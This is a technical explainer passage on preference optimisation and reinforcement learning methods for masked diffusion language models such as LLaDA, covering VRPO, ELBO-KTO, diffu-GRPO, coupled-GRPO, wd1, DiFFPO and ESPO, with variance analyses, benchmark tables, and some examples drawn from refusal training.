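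For comparison, the researchers trained LLaDA with naive DPO, which uses one draw per ELBO and independent masks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. HumanEval and MBPP test coding. Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MTBench use GPT-4 to grade open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | LLaDA Instruct | Naive DPO | VRPO (LLaDA 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
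| Math | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MTBench | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Naive DPO made the model worse on four of the nine benchmarks, including IFEval, while VRPO improved it on all nine. Both used the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. But VRPO used eight times as many draws, so the table doesn't show how much each technique contributed.

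Some of the improvements are small compared with the variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues repeated VRPO training with two more random seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals for six benchmarks. The intervals for GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval lie entirely above LLaDA's original scores. The intervals for GPQA and MBPP include the original score, and the one for Math just touches it.

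A test on public data gave weaker results. On Math Step DPO 10K, a set of about 10,000 mathematics preference pairs, naive DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 77.1, while VRPO raised it by only 0.2 points, to 78.8.

The gains also depend on the decoding rule. The results above are the best for each benchmark, but Zhu and colleagues also report three benchmarks under all three rules. Each cell shows the score before and after VRPO.

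| Decoding rule | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random remasking | 53.2 → 55.7 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 55.2 → 59.4 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 69.4 → 70.3 | 49.4 → 47.0 | 62.2 → 60.1 |
| Decoding in blocks | 78.6 → 83.3 | 47.6 → 52.4 | 61.7 → 66.2 |

LLaDA 1.5 was tested with the low-confidence rule changed so that it no longer favoured end-of-text tokens, a preference that had caused LLaDA's earlier collapse on GSM8K. Two scores under that rule still fell after preference training. Every score rose under random remasking, which matches the random generation order that the ELBO describes. Block decoding also benefited, but the mixed results for low-confidence remasking show that a gap between the ELBO's order and the decoding order can cancel the gains from preference training.

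### Which technique made the difference

To separate the effects of the three techniques, Zhu and colleagues trained more models with different numbers of draws, with and without shared masks. They estimated the variances on 128 preference pairs, repeating each calculation eight times. They estimated the gradient variance from only one layer because storing gradients for the whole model would have taken too much memory. The first row below is naive DPO, for which they give no variances.

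| Draws per ELBO | Shared masks | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | – | 80.7 | 48.2 | 62.0 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |

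Going from one to four draws with shared masks improved all nine benchmarks, and going from four to eight improved most of them a little more. The 20-fold fall in score variance, from 44.0 to 2.2, is harder to explain, because four independent draws should reduce the variance only by a factor of four. A few extreme pairs may have inflated the figure for one draw.

Spreading the draws over more masking levels also reduced the variance, as expected. With four draws in total, the score variance was 2.2 for four levels, 4.7 for two levels with two masks each, and 7.3 for one level with four masks. Fitting the variance formula to 2.2 and 7.3 implies that about three quarters of the noise comes from the masking level. GSM8K scores fell as the variance rose, from 82.8 to 82.3 to 81.4.

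Zhu and colleagues also measured the score variance with the masking level fixed at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. It ranged from 0.62 to 1.26, a small spread compared with the effects of the other changes. They concluded that searching for a particularly good level would gain little.

Shared masks had by far the largest effect on the score variance. With four draws, they reduced it from 2183.7 to 2.2, a factor of almost 1,000. If the trained and reference estimates are about equally noisy, that implies a correlation of about 0.999 between them.

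### The puzzle of shared sampling

A variance of 2183.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 47 in the preference score. The score includes the factor β, so the underlying combination of ELBOs has a standard deviation above 230. Yet removing shared masks lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.8 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.7.

With that much noise, chance largely determines the weight of a pair. If the errors are normally distributed around a correct score of zero, the weight falls between 0.05 and 0.95 (an estimated score between −3 and 3) only about 5% of the time. Otherwise the pair counts almost fully or hardly at all, depending on which masks were sampled. The noise also inflates the loss, whose expected value would be about 18.7 instead of 0.69. In the training curves, the loss axis covers 0.4 to 1.0 for runs with shared masks and 10 to 70 for runs without them.

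Two features of DPO probably limit the damage. The weight stays between 0 and 1 however wrong the score is, and when a pair's correct score is zero, the noisy weight still averages 0.5, which is correct. The model learns from such a pair irregularly, as if it skipped the pair half the time and counted it double otherwise. The losses with shared masks suggest that most scores stayed fairly small during LLaDA 1.5's single pass over the data. The errors could matter more in longer training. Once a pair's correct score reaches 3, its weight should be about 0.05, but noise with a standard deviation of 47 would keep the average weight near 0.47, and the model would go on training hard on a pair it had already learned.

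The other is that shared masks don't reduce the noise in ∇ŝ, since the reference model doesn't contribute to it. Without shared masks, the gradient variance rose about fourfold, from 2.5 to 10.6. Taking more draws reduces the noise in both the weight and ∇ŝ, which may be why it helped more reliably. The run with four draws and independent masks had 50 times the score variance of the run with one draw and shared masks, but its gradient variance was slightly lower and it did better on eight of the nine benchmarks. Gradient variance therefore seems to predict the results better than score variance does, though six configurations and a single layer are weak evidence.

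The weight on each update also isn't entirely random. Without shared masks, it tends to be high when the preferred response has many masked tokens, because the trained model's likelihood estimate for that response is then low. It also tends to be high when the rejected response has few masked tokens, because the estimate for that response is then high. The updates therefore favor heavily masked versions of preferred responses and lightly masked versions of rejected ones. It is unclear whether this helps or harms the model.

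Zhu and colleagues argue that VRPO improves optimization, meaning how well training minimizes the loss, while benchmark scores also depend on how well the model generalizes. They suggest that independent masks might expose the model to more varied patterns in the data, which could help on some tasks. But the trained model gets the same number of masks either way, because the additional masks go only to the reference model, which isn't being trained. Any extra variety would have to come from the random weights.

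The benchmark differences are also uncertain, because each ablation setting appears to be a single training run. Across the three full VRPO runs, GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, so a drop of 0.8 could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of this repeated-run analysis because GPT-4's grading adds its own variation. The clearest loss was on HumanEval, where the score fell from 51.2 to 47.0. That drop amounts to seven of the test's 164 problems and is larger than the standard deviation of 0.7 across the full runs.

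The ablation supports using shared sampling as a precaution, since it makes the loss much steadier and requires no extra computation. It doesn't show that preference training fails without shared sampling.

The limitations Zhu and colleagues list include the additional computation and the lack of a method for adapting the masking levels during training. They acknowledge that noise may not be the only cause of instability, and that preference data may fit poorly with the way a masked diffusion model learns. They propose using the same techniques in reinforcement learning, but tested them only with DPO. In the preprint, they conceded that the benefits were limited on some benchmarks, naming MTBench and Arena-Hard, but the later version omits this from its list of limitations.

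As an alternative to ELBO-based preference training, *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) applies preferences to separate steps of the diffusion process. This raised the GSM8K score of LLaDA 8B Instruct from 78.6 to 81.2. VRPO's score of 83.3 is higher, but the two methods used different preference data.

### Training on single labels

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user's thumbs-down or a safety filter's flag labels only one. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that uses such labels, to masked diffusion models. The adapted version is called ELBO-KTO.

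For each labelled response, the developer estimates how much the ELBO has risen or fallen relative to the reference model:

$$\hat{r}_i = \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss for a batch of m responses is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta\, z_i\,[\hat{r}_i - \hat{b}\,]\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{r}_j$$

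Here z_i is 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, and λ_i lets the developer give the two labels different weights. Training raises the ELBO of good responses relative to the batch average and lowers that of bad ones. KTO normally compares each response with the divergence between the two models, which would take too much computation to estimate for a diffusion model. The batch average replaces this divergence and needs no additional computation. Each response needs two ELBOs instead of the four for a preference pair, which roughly halves the memory required.

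Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on two public datasets. The first, kto-mix-14k, has about 13,500 labelled training examples. The second, UltraFeedback-Binary, has 61,100 preference pairs, which they split into separate good and bad examples. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They had it judge each pair in both orders and counted ties as half a win, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

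| Answers compared with LLaDA's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's good responses | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| The dataset's bad responses | 47.3% | 40.0% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave ELBO-KTO similar rates of 63.8% and 62.2%. The results don't show that ELBO-KTO is a better method than VRPO, because LLaDA 1.5 was trained on a much larger, different dataset, while ELBO-KTO was trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts. Jindal and colleagues say the comparison is not like for like, and they list human evaluation as future work.

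The model mostly kept its other abilities. After training on UltraFeedback-Binary, its GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8, its HumanEval score stayed the same, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 0.75 points. The win rate fell much further when Jindal and colleagues removed some of the good examples from kto-mix-14k than when they removed bad ones. That could be a problem for a developer with many flagged answers but few good ones.

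Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2026) also tested VRPO's techniques in their own method and reported the results in workshop slides with the same title. The win rates are for kto-mix-14k.

| Masking levels | Masks per level | Shared masks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 57.0% |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 62.5% |
| 8 | 1 | Yes | 65.9% |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 64.6% |
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 66.0% |
| 8 | 1 | No | 61.1% |

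More draws helped again, but spreading them over different masking levels did not, since eight masks at one level did as well as one at each of eight levels. The 90% confidence interval for the main result extends about two points either way, so the small differences between these arrangements mean little.

Shared masks raised the win rate by 4.8 points, a clearer benefit than in the DPO experiments. The shape of the loss may explain the difference. In ELBO-KTO, an example's weight is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is greatest when the response is close to the batch average and falls toward zero as it moves away in either direction. A large error in either direction therefore leaves the example with almost no weight, whereas in DPO an error in one direction gives the pair its full weight. If the quantity inside σ has a standard deviation of 10, the average of σ(1 − σ) falls from 0.25 to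 about 0.04.

The same reasoning would explain why subtracting the batch average is so useful, since it keeps responses near the point where the weight is greatest. Jindal and colleagues found that this subtraction raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points across three training settings.

### Preference training in LLaDA2.0

Bie and colleagues also used DPO after instruction tuning for both sizes of LLaDA2.0, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. They name safety as one of the aims of this later training. They rewrote the DPO objective in terms of the model's loss for filling in masked tokens, the same basic substitution as in VRPO.

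The bound is different, though, because LLaDA2.0 is a block diffusion model, trained for block-wise decoding. Bie and colleagues kept this arrangement for DPO. When the model predicts a masked token, it conditions on all earlier blocks in full, plus the unmasked tokens of the current block. The ELBO then averages only over orders that finish one block before starting the next. For the six-token refusal "I can't help with that.", two blocks of three tokens leave 36 possible orders instead of 720. If the model generates text in the same blocks, training and decoding use the same block order, and the decoding gap comes only from decoding within each block.

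## Reinforcement learning with one-pass likelihood approximations

DPO trains on fixed responses and needs four ELBOs per preference pair, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new responses, and GRPO needs the likelihood of each one again at every update. If the model writes eight responses to a prompt and makes eight updates from them, GRPO needs 64 likelihoods under the current model and eight each under the old and reference models, or 80 in total. With eight draws per ELBO, that is 640 passes through the network, compared with 32 for a preference pair in VRPO. With the 128 draws that Nie and colleagues used to evaluate LLaDA, it is 10,240.

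Memory is also a problem, because training has to store the intermediate results of every pass that contributes to the gradient. For these reasons, *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimates each likelihood from a single pass. Its method, diffu-GRPO, removes nearly all the Monte Carlo noise but introduces a systematic error. Later methods try to reduce that error, or its effect on training, using at most two more passes.

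### One pass over a fully masked response

diffu-GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt in the usual way, with up to 256 tokens each.
2. A program scores the responses. The advantage of each is its reward minus the group average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.
3. The training code masks the entire response and a random selection of the prompt's tokens.
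4. The current, old and reference models each make one pass over this input, which gives a probability for every token of the response.
5. The ratios of these probabilities go into the GRPO objective, and the current model is ready for its next update.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat several times, with a new prompt mask each time, before the model writes new responses. If x′ is the partly masked prompt, the estimate is

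$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_i \mid x', \square \cdots \square)$$

This estimate treats the tokens as independent, which Zhao and colleagues call a mean-field approximation. If the prompt were intact, the estimate would be the exact log-likelihood for a decoder that fills in every position in one step. It would also be a single draw of the ELBO with every token masked. In the earlier two-token example, that draw was −1.609, while the ELBO was −0.969.

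The prompt masks are meant to prevent overfitting by giving each update a slightly different version of the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that they could make 12 or 24 updates from each batch of responses instead of the typical limit of two, which reduced the time spent generating text. On GSM8K, masking 10% or 30% of the prompt gave slightly better rewards than no masking, while masking 70% made rewards fall sharply after 3,000 steps.

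When Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on code in *DiffuCoder*, masking 15% of the prompt gave no stable improvement in reward, and they left prompts intact. In safety training, a mask might also hide the word that makes a request harmful. The update would then reinforce refusing what looks like a harmless question.

### What the independence assumption loses

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with two words, "Sorry, no" half the time and "Sure, here" the other half. With both words masked, the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 in its position. Once one word is revealed, it gives the matching word a probability of 1. Suppose an update lowers this probability to 0.6 but leaves the predictions with both words masked unchanged.

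| Response | Probability before | Probability after | One-pass estimate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry, no | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Sure, here | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Sorry, here | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Sure, no | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The refusal's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so its importance ratio should be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, but the one-pass ratio is 1. The one-pass estimate also misses that a fifth of the responses now begin with an apology and then comply. The ELBO would give the correct ratio here because it also scores each word with the other one visible.

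diffu-GRPO never scores a response token with other response tokens visible, so the reward gradient can change predictions made in that context only indirectly, through the weights that all predictions share. These predictions matter in an attack like DIJA, which supplies text around the masks.

The error grows as decoding proceeds. In *DiFFPO*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared the one-pass predictions with those the decoder used, on 100 prompts from each of their datasets. The two agree for the first token, before any of the response is visible, and their average divergence rises with every step after that. Gong and colleagues found that when the whole response is masked, the model is most confident about the positions just after the prompt, and they argue that one-pass training therefore updates early tokens too aggressively.

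Even so, diffu-GRPO improved LLaDA 8B Instruct in all 12 of the main comparisons in *d1*, which cover four tests at three response lengths. At a response length of 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 32.4% to 37.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic on three given numbers, and from 6.7% to 12.9% on 4×4 Sudoku. The full recipe, which Zhao and colleagues call d1, first fine-tunes the model on 1,000 worked solutions and gave further gains in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

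These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Zhao and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps from step 600 and reported the best one. They also describe the gains on code as consistent, although the HumanEval score fell from 37.8 to 34.8 with 512 tokens. Still, the method clearly works to some extent. A likely reason is that the fully masked predictions determine the decoder's first choices, and later tokens depend on those.

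### Leaving part of the response visible

One remedy is to mask only part of the response. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) do this in *MMaDA* with UniGRPO, a method they developed for a model that handles both text and images. UniGRPO leaves the prompt intact and masks a different share of the response at each update. It still needs only one pass per response under each model, but it scores only the masked tokens, so at a masking level of 0.3, about 70% of the response is not scored in that update.

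A random masking level also brings back Monte Carlo noise. UniGRPO limits this noise by spacing the levels evenly over successive updates. If the first of five updates uses step 100 of a 1,000-step masking schedule, the others use steps 300, 500, 700 and 900. The five updates together cover the whole range, although each still depends on a single level.

UniGRPO's weighting also differs from the ELBO's because, as *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) notes, it leaves out the factor 1/t. Heavily masked versions of a response therefore count for more than they do in the ELBO, because they have more tokens to score. *MMaDA* also prints the ratio as one log-probability divided by another. GRPO needs the exponential of their difference, which is how *wd1* reads the formula.

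Yang and colleagues compared UniGRPO with d1's masking on GSM8K, starting from the same checkpoint. The reward was 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required format. UniGRPO had higher rewards throughout training, and evenly spaced masking levels gave steadier rewards than fully random ones. These are training rewards, so they don't measure how much test accuracy improved. The finished MMaDA model scored 73.4 on GSM8K against 70.7 for LLaDA, but MMaDA had also received further pretraining and fine-tuning on worked solutions.

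### Complementary masks

Coupled-GRPO, the method Gong and colleagues used to train their 7B coding model DiffuCoder, gives every token a score at every update. It masks a random part of the response in one pass and the remaining part in another. A third pass masks everything, as in diffu-GRPO. For the six-token refusal, the three inputs might be:

| Pass | Response |
|---|---|
| Random mask | I □ □ with □ . |
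| Complementary mask | □ can't help □ that □ |
| Full mask | □ □ □ □ □ □ |

The estimate for each token combines its score under the full mask with its score in whichever partial pass masked it. This takes three passes per response under each model.

Gong and colleagues analyse the paired masks as antithetic sampling in the usual statistical sense. When one mask covers few tokens, its complement covers many, so one score tends to be too high and the other too low. In the invented 100-token response from earlier, the average log-probability falls evenly as more tokens are masked. A draw with 25 masked tokens gives an ELBO estimate of about −54, and its complement gives about −145. Their average is −99, close to the true ELBO of −100, and every other split gives the same average. The average of two independent draws would have a standard deviation of about 37. Real log-probabilities don't fall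 so evenly, so the errors will cancel less completely. VRPO's shared sampling instead cancels errors between two models.

Some systematic error remains because the full-mask pass still does not account for the dependencies between tokens. The scaling also looks wrong, at least as Gong and colleagues print the formula. Each partial score is weighted by 1/t, so it already estimates the whole ELBO. The formula adds the two partial scores to the full-mask score and divides by two, which on average gives the ELBO plus half the one-pass estimate. This tends to exaggerate changes in likelihood.

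Gong and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on 21,000 programming problems, rewarding it for correct formatting and for the share of test cases it passed. HumanEval+ adds stricter tests to HumanEval, and BigCodeBench has more practical tasks.

| DiffuCoder 7B | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 35.7 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 73.2 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 40.4 |
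| Coupled-GRPO, leave-one-out average | 70.7 | 62.2 | 79.6 | 41.2 |
| Full mask only | 66.5 | 59.1 | 77.0 | 38.0 |
| Independent masks, same number of passes | 68.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 40.4 |

The leave-one-out row shows roughly how noisy these results are. In that run, the advantage compares each response with the average of the other responses in its group. For a group of G responses, this only multiplies every advantage by G/(G−1), so the two coupled runs are nearly the same experiment, yet their HumanEval+ scores differ by 6.1 points. The lead of complementary over independent masks, which is 5.5 points on HumanEval+ and 0.3 on MBPP, could therefore be chance. The evidence against full masking is somewhat stronger, since that run came last among the trained models on all four benchmarks.

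Something other than likelihood error may limit these gains. Gong and colleagues also applied ordinary GRPO to an autoregressive coding model, whose likelihoods are exact. Its MBPP score rose from 80.1 to 84.4, but its HumanEval score fell from 82.9 to 80.5.

### Training without the importance ratio

Another option is to keep the crude likelihood estimate and limit the effect of its errors. Tang and colleagues' method, wd1, removes the importance ratio because the exponential in it magnifies those errors.

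The derivation starts from a version of the training objective that penalizes divergence from the old model. The exact optimal solution multiplies each response's probability under the old model by a factor that grows exponentially with the advantage, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Fitting the current model to this solution means raising the log-likelihood of the sampled responses, with larger weights for those with higher advantages.

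Taken alone, this would reinforce bad responses too, because every weight is positive. If all the responses in a group were wrong, training would make them all more likely. wd1 therefore subtracts a second set of weights that favours low advantages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd1}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(w_i^- - w_i^+\big)\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i^{\pm} = \frac{\exp(\pm\hat{A}_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\pm\hat{A}_j)}$$

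The advantage is again the reward minus the group average. In the earlier group of three refusals with a reward of 1 and one set of instructions with a reward of 0, the advantage is 0.25 for each refusal and −0.75 for the instructions. The net weight is 0.12 in favour of each refusal and 0.37 against the instructions. If all four rewards were equal, the weights would cancel and the model would not change.

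The log-likelihood in this loss is still d1's one-pass estimate, with its masked prompt. Errors in the estimate are no longer exponentiated, but wd1 keeps the independence assumption. It saves computation because it needs no likelihoods from the old model, and Tang and colleagues also drop the reference model. For eight updates, they count eight likelihood passes per response, compared with ten for d1. The saving could be larger, since d1's published algorithm evaluates all three models under each new prompt mask, which would take 24 passes. In their tests, a training step took 81 seconds with wd1 and 104 with d1.

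Tang and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on the same four tasks and training data as d1. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 256-token responses. The diffu-GRPO row is Tang and colleagues' own reproduction.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| diffu-GRPO | 80.7 | 34.4 | 27.0 | 16.1 |
| wd1 | 80.8 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 76.4 |

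wd1 was far better on the puzzles and no better on the mathematics. Much of the Sudoku gain came from longer training: wd1 had reached only 25.2% after 5,000 steps, and the 76.4% came after 12,500. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because wd1 changes how much each response counts at the same time. The second set of weights turned out to be essential. Without it, the GSM8K score fell to 65.7, well below the untrained model's.

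An extension, wd1++, also trains on the model's intermediate predictions during decoding, so it belongs with the methods that treat each denoising step as a separate decision. It reached 84.5 on GSM8K with 20 training steps. Tang and colleagues attribute this speed mainly to the exponential weights.

### Scoring tokens in a state the decoder reached

The random masks in UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO restore some context, but they may create partly filled responses that the decoder never produced. DiFFPO instead takes a partly filled response from the actual generation process. At each update, it picks a random step in the generation of the response. It scores the tokens written up to that step with the whole response masked, as d1 does, and scores the later tokens with the response as it stood at that step. This takes two passes per response under each model.

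In the two-word example, suppose the decoder wrote "Sorry" first. If the random step falls after that word, the updated model's estimate for the refusal is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is correct. If the step falls at the start, the estimate is still 0.25. In a longer response, the estimate still treats the tokens written after the chosen step as independent of one another, so part of the original error remains. DiFFPO also narrows the decoding gap, because its partial responses come from real decoding rather than random masking.

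Zhao, Liang and colleagues prove that, on average, their estimate is at least as close to the true predictions as d1's. The proof assumes that a more recent state of the response always gives a better prediction than an older one, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

They also regard the approximate likelihood as describing a second model, the surrogate, which shares its weights with the real one. Training improves the surrogate, and the hope is that the real model improves with it. If the divergence between the two is at most ε² and rewards lie between 0 and M, the real model's expected reward R satisfies

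$$R_{\text{real}} \ge R_{\text{surrogate}} - \sqrt{2}\,M\varepsilon$$

With a maximum reward of 1, this bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.5, because the permitted loss is then as large as the reward itself. The divergence covers the whole response, so small errors on hundreds of tokens could easily add up to more than that. The responses are generated by the real model rather than the surrogate, and DiFFPO corrects for this by weighting them by the ratio of surrogate to real probability. This helps remove bias but adds another ratio, which can itself be noisy.

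Zhao, Liang and colleagues report that DiFFPO outperforms d1 on mathematics and planning benchmarks, most clearly on planning. DiFFPO can also train the decoding rule by having the model choose, for each prompt, how much uncertainty to accept when it fills in several tokens at once. In their tests, training both the model and the decoding rule gave higher accuracy with fewer decoding passes than training only the model.

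### Rewards for correct answers, not refusals

None of these experiments rewarded a model for refusing a harmful request. Apart from MMaDA's image tasks, the rewards came mainly from checking an answer, a puzzle solution or a program's output, usually with an additional reward for correct formatting.

Likelihood errors would differ more between good and bad responses in refusal training than in mathematics, where right and wrong solutions to a problem are often of similar length. Refusals are usually short, while harmful answers are usually long. The one-pass error grows over the course of decoding, so it would be largest for the harmful answers, which training needs to make less likely.

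## Reinforcement learning with whole-response likelihood bounds

Most of the one-pass methods keep GRPO's token ratios but replace the left-to-right probabilities in them. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) drops the token ratios. Its method, ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimization (ESPO), treats a whole response as a single action with a single likelihood, which the ELBO approximates. This use of the ELBO is easier to justify, but its likelihood ratio is the exponential of a noisy estimate, and most related methods try to control that noise.

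### One ratio per response

The ELBO is a sum of per-token terms, and UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO use versions of these terms to compute token ratios. But only the complete sum bounds a likelihood. A single term averages a token's log-probability over many contexts, including some in which later tokens are visible, so it cannot be interpreted as a left-to-right probability. GRPO's reward applies to the whole response, so one ratio per response is enough.

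ESPO's ratio divides the difference between the two ELBOs by the length of the response:

$$\rho = \exp\left[\frac{\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta(y \mid x) - \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{L}\right]$$

Ou, Han and colleagues found the ratio practically unusable without dividing the ELBO difference by response length, because the difference grows with length. If an update raises the ELBO by 0.1 per token, a 256-token response gains 25.6, and the undivided ratio is about 10^11. Dividing the gain by 256 gives a ratio of 1.11. They took the idea of dividing by length from GSPO, a method for autoregressive models.

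The divided ratio is the L-th root of the importance ratio, so it corrects for much less drift. If a response has become twice as likely, the importance ratio is 2, but ESPO's ratio is 1.12 for a six-token refusal and 1.003 for a 256-token answer. The clip also becomes very loose. With ε at 0.2, it doesn't affect a good 256-token response until the response's ELBO has risen by 47.

To test the design, Ou, Han and colleagues trained on Sudoku with four combinations of ratio and likelihood estimate. The two versions with one-pass estimates barely learned, whether the ratio covered a token or the whole response. The version with token ratios and ELBO contributions did well at first and then collapsed. Only the version with the whole-response ratio and the ELBO learned quickly and stayed stable.

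They attribute the collapse to splitting up the ELBO, but noise could explain it equally well. Suppose a draw masks two of 256 tokens, so each gets a weight of 128, and an update has raised the log-probability of one of them by 0.02. That token's contribution rises by 2.56, and its ratio is 12.9. The whole-response version divides the same 2.56 by 256 before taking the exponential, so the ratio is 1.01. The ablation changes both what the ratio means and how sensitive it is to noise, so it can't show which change is responsible for the collapse.

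In the main experiments, ESPO used two draws per ELBO. It shared masks between models and used complementary masks within each draw. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over response lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 75.9 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| with diffu-GRPO | 78.0 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
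| with wd1 | 80.1 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| with ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 79.3 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| with diffu-GRPO | 80.2 | 45.1 | 30.8 | 61.7 |
| with wd1 | 80.5 | 45.8 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| with ESPO | 81.3 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 71.8 |

The gains are large on the puzzles and modest on mathematics. One-pass estimates can work on Sudoku, where diffu-GRPO raised Dream's score from 8.5 to 61.7. Tang and colleagues' wd1 reached only 23.1 on LLaDA here, but it scored 76.4 in their own tests after much longer training.

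Extra draws increased training time proportionally less than they increased the number of likelihood passes, because generating the responses takes most of the time. In ESPO's coding runs, the model needed 256 passes to generate a response. Going from one draw to four lengthened 100 training steps from 5.6 to 9.1 hours, an increase of 61%, whereas the computation VRPO needs grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. The additional draws made learning much faster on Sudoku but did little for Countdown.

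### What noise does to the ratio

Let Δ be the correct difference between the current and old ELBOs, and suppose the estimate of it carries Gaussian noise with variance v. Without the division by length, the average ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\Delta + \text{noise}}\big] = e^{\Delta}\, e^{v/2}$$

The estimate of Δ is unbiased, but the ratio is too high on average by a factor of exp(v/2), or about 1.65 when v is 1. As in the DPO loss, the bias comes from applying a convex function to a noisy estimate, so only a smaller v reduces it.

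The inflation would act like a higher learning rate if v were the same for every response, but long responses have noisier estimates. If the variance v is 0.1 for a refusal and 2 for a long harmful answer, the inflation factors are 1.05 and 2.72, so the harmful answer counts for much more in the update than it should.

Clipping makes the bias more lopsided. GRPO zeroes the gradient of a response with a positive advantage once its ratio passes 1 + ε, and of one with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Noise can push a ratio past either limit even when the model hasn't changed. But GRPO doesn't cap a high ratio on a response with a negative advantage, because the minimum in its objective selects the unclipped term. The table shows the effect for a correct ratio of 1 and ε = 0.2, ignoring noise in the gradient of the ELBO. The last two columns give the average weight on a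 response's gradient, which should be 1.

| Variance v | Average ratio | Good responses clipped by chance | Average weight, good responses | Average weight, bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 3% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 43% | 0.34 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 46% | 0.21 | 7.26 |

At a variance of 1, a bad response already has about four times the weight of a good one.

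Zhu and colleagues suggested using VRPO's techniques in reinforcement learning, but didn't test this. The techniques keep each ELBO estimate unbiased, and shared masks make the GRPO ratio exactly 1 while the two models are identical. Once the models differ, some noise remains, and taking the exponential turns it into bias. VRPO's techniques can therefore reduce the ratio's bias but not eliminate it.

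In VRPO's measurements, the preference score still had a variance of 1.0 with eight draws and shared masks. The score includes a factor of β, which was 0.2, so the combination of ELBOs before scaling had a variance of 25. If the two responses contributed equally, each difference between the trained and reference models had a variance of 12.5, which would inflate a ratio about 500 times. The current and old models in GRPO are only a few updates apart, so the variance of their difference should be far smaller. The drift penalty, though, compares the current model with the reference, as DPO does.

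ESPO's division by length almost eliminates the inflation. For a 256-token response it divides the variance by 65,536, so 12.5 becomes 0.0002.

### The estimator for the drift penalty

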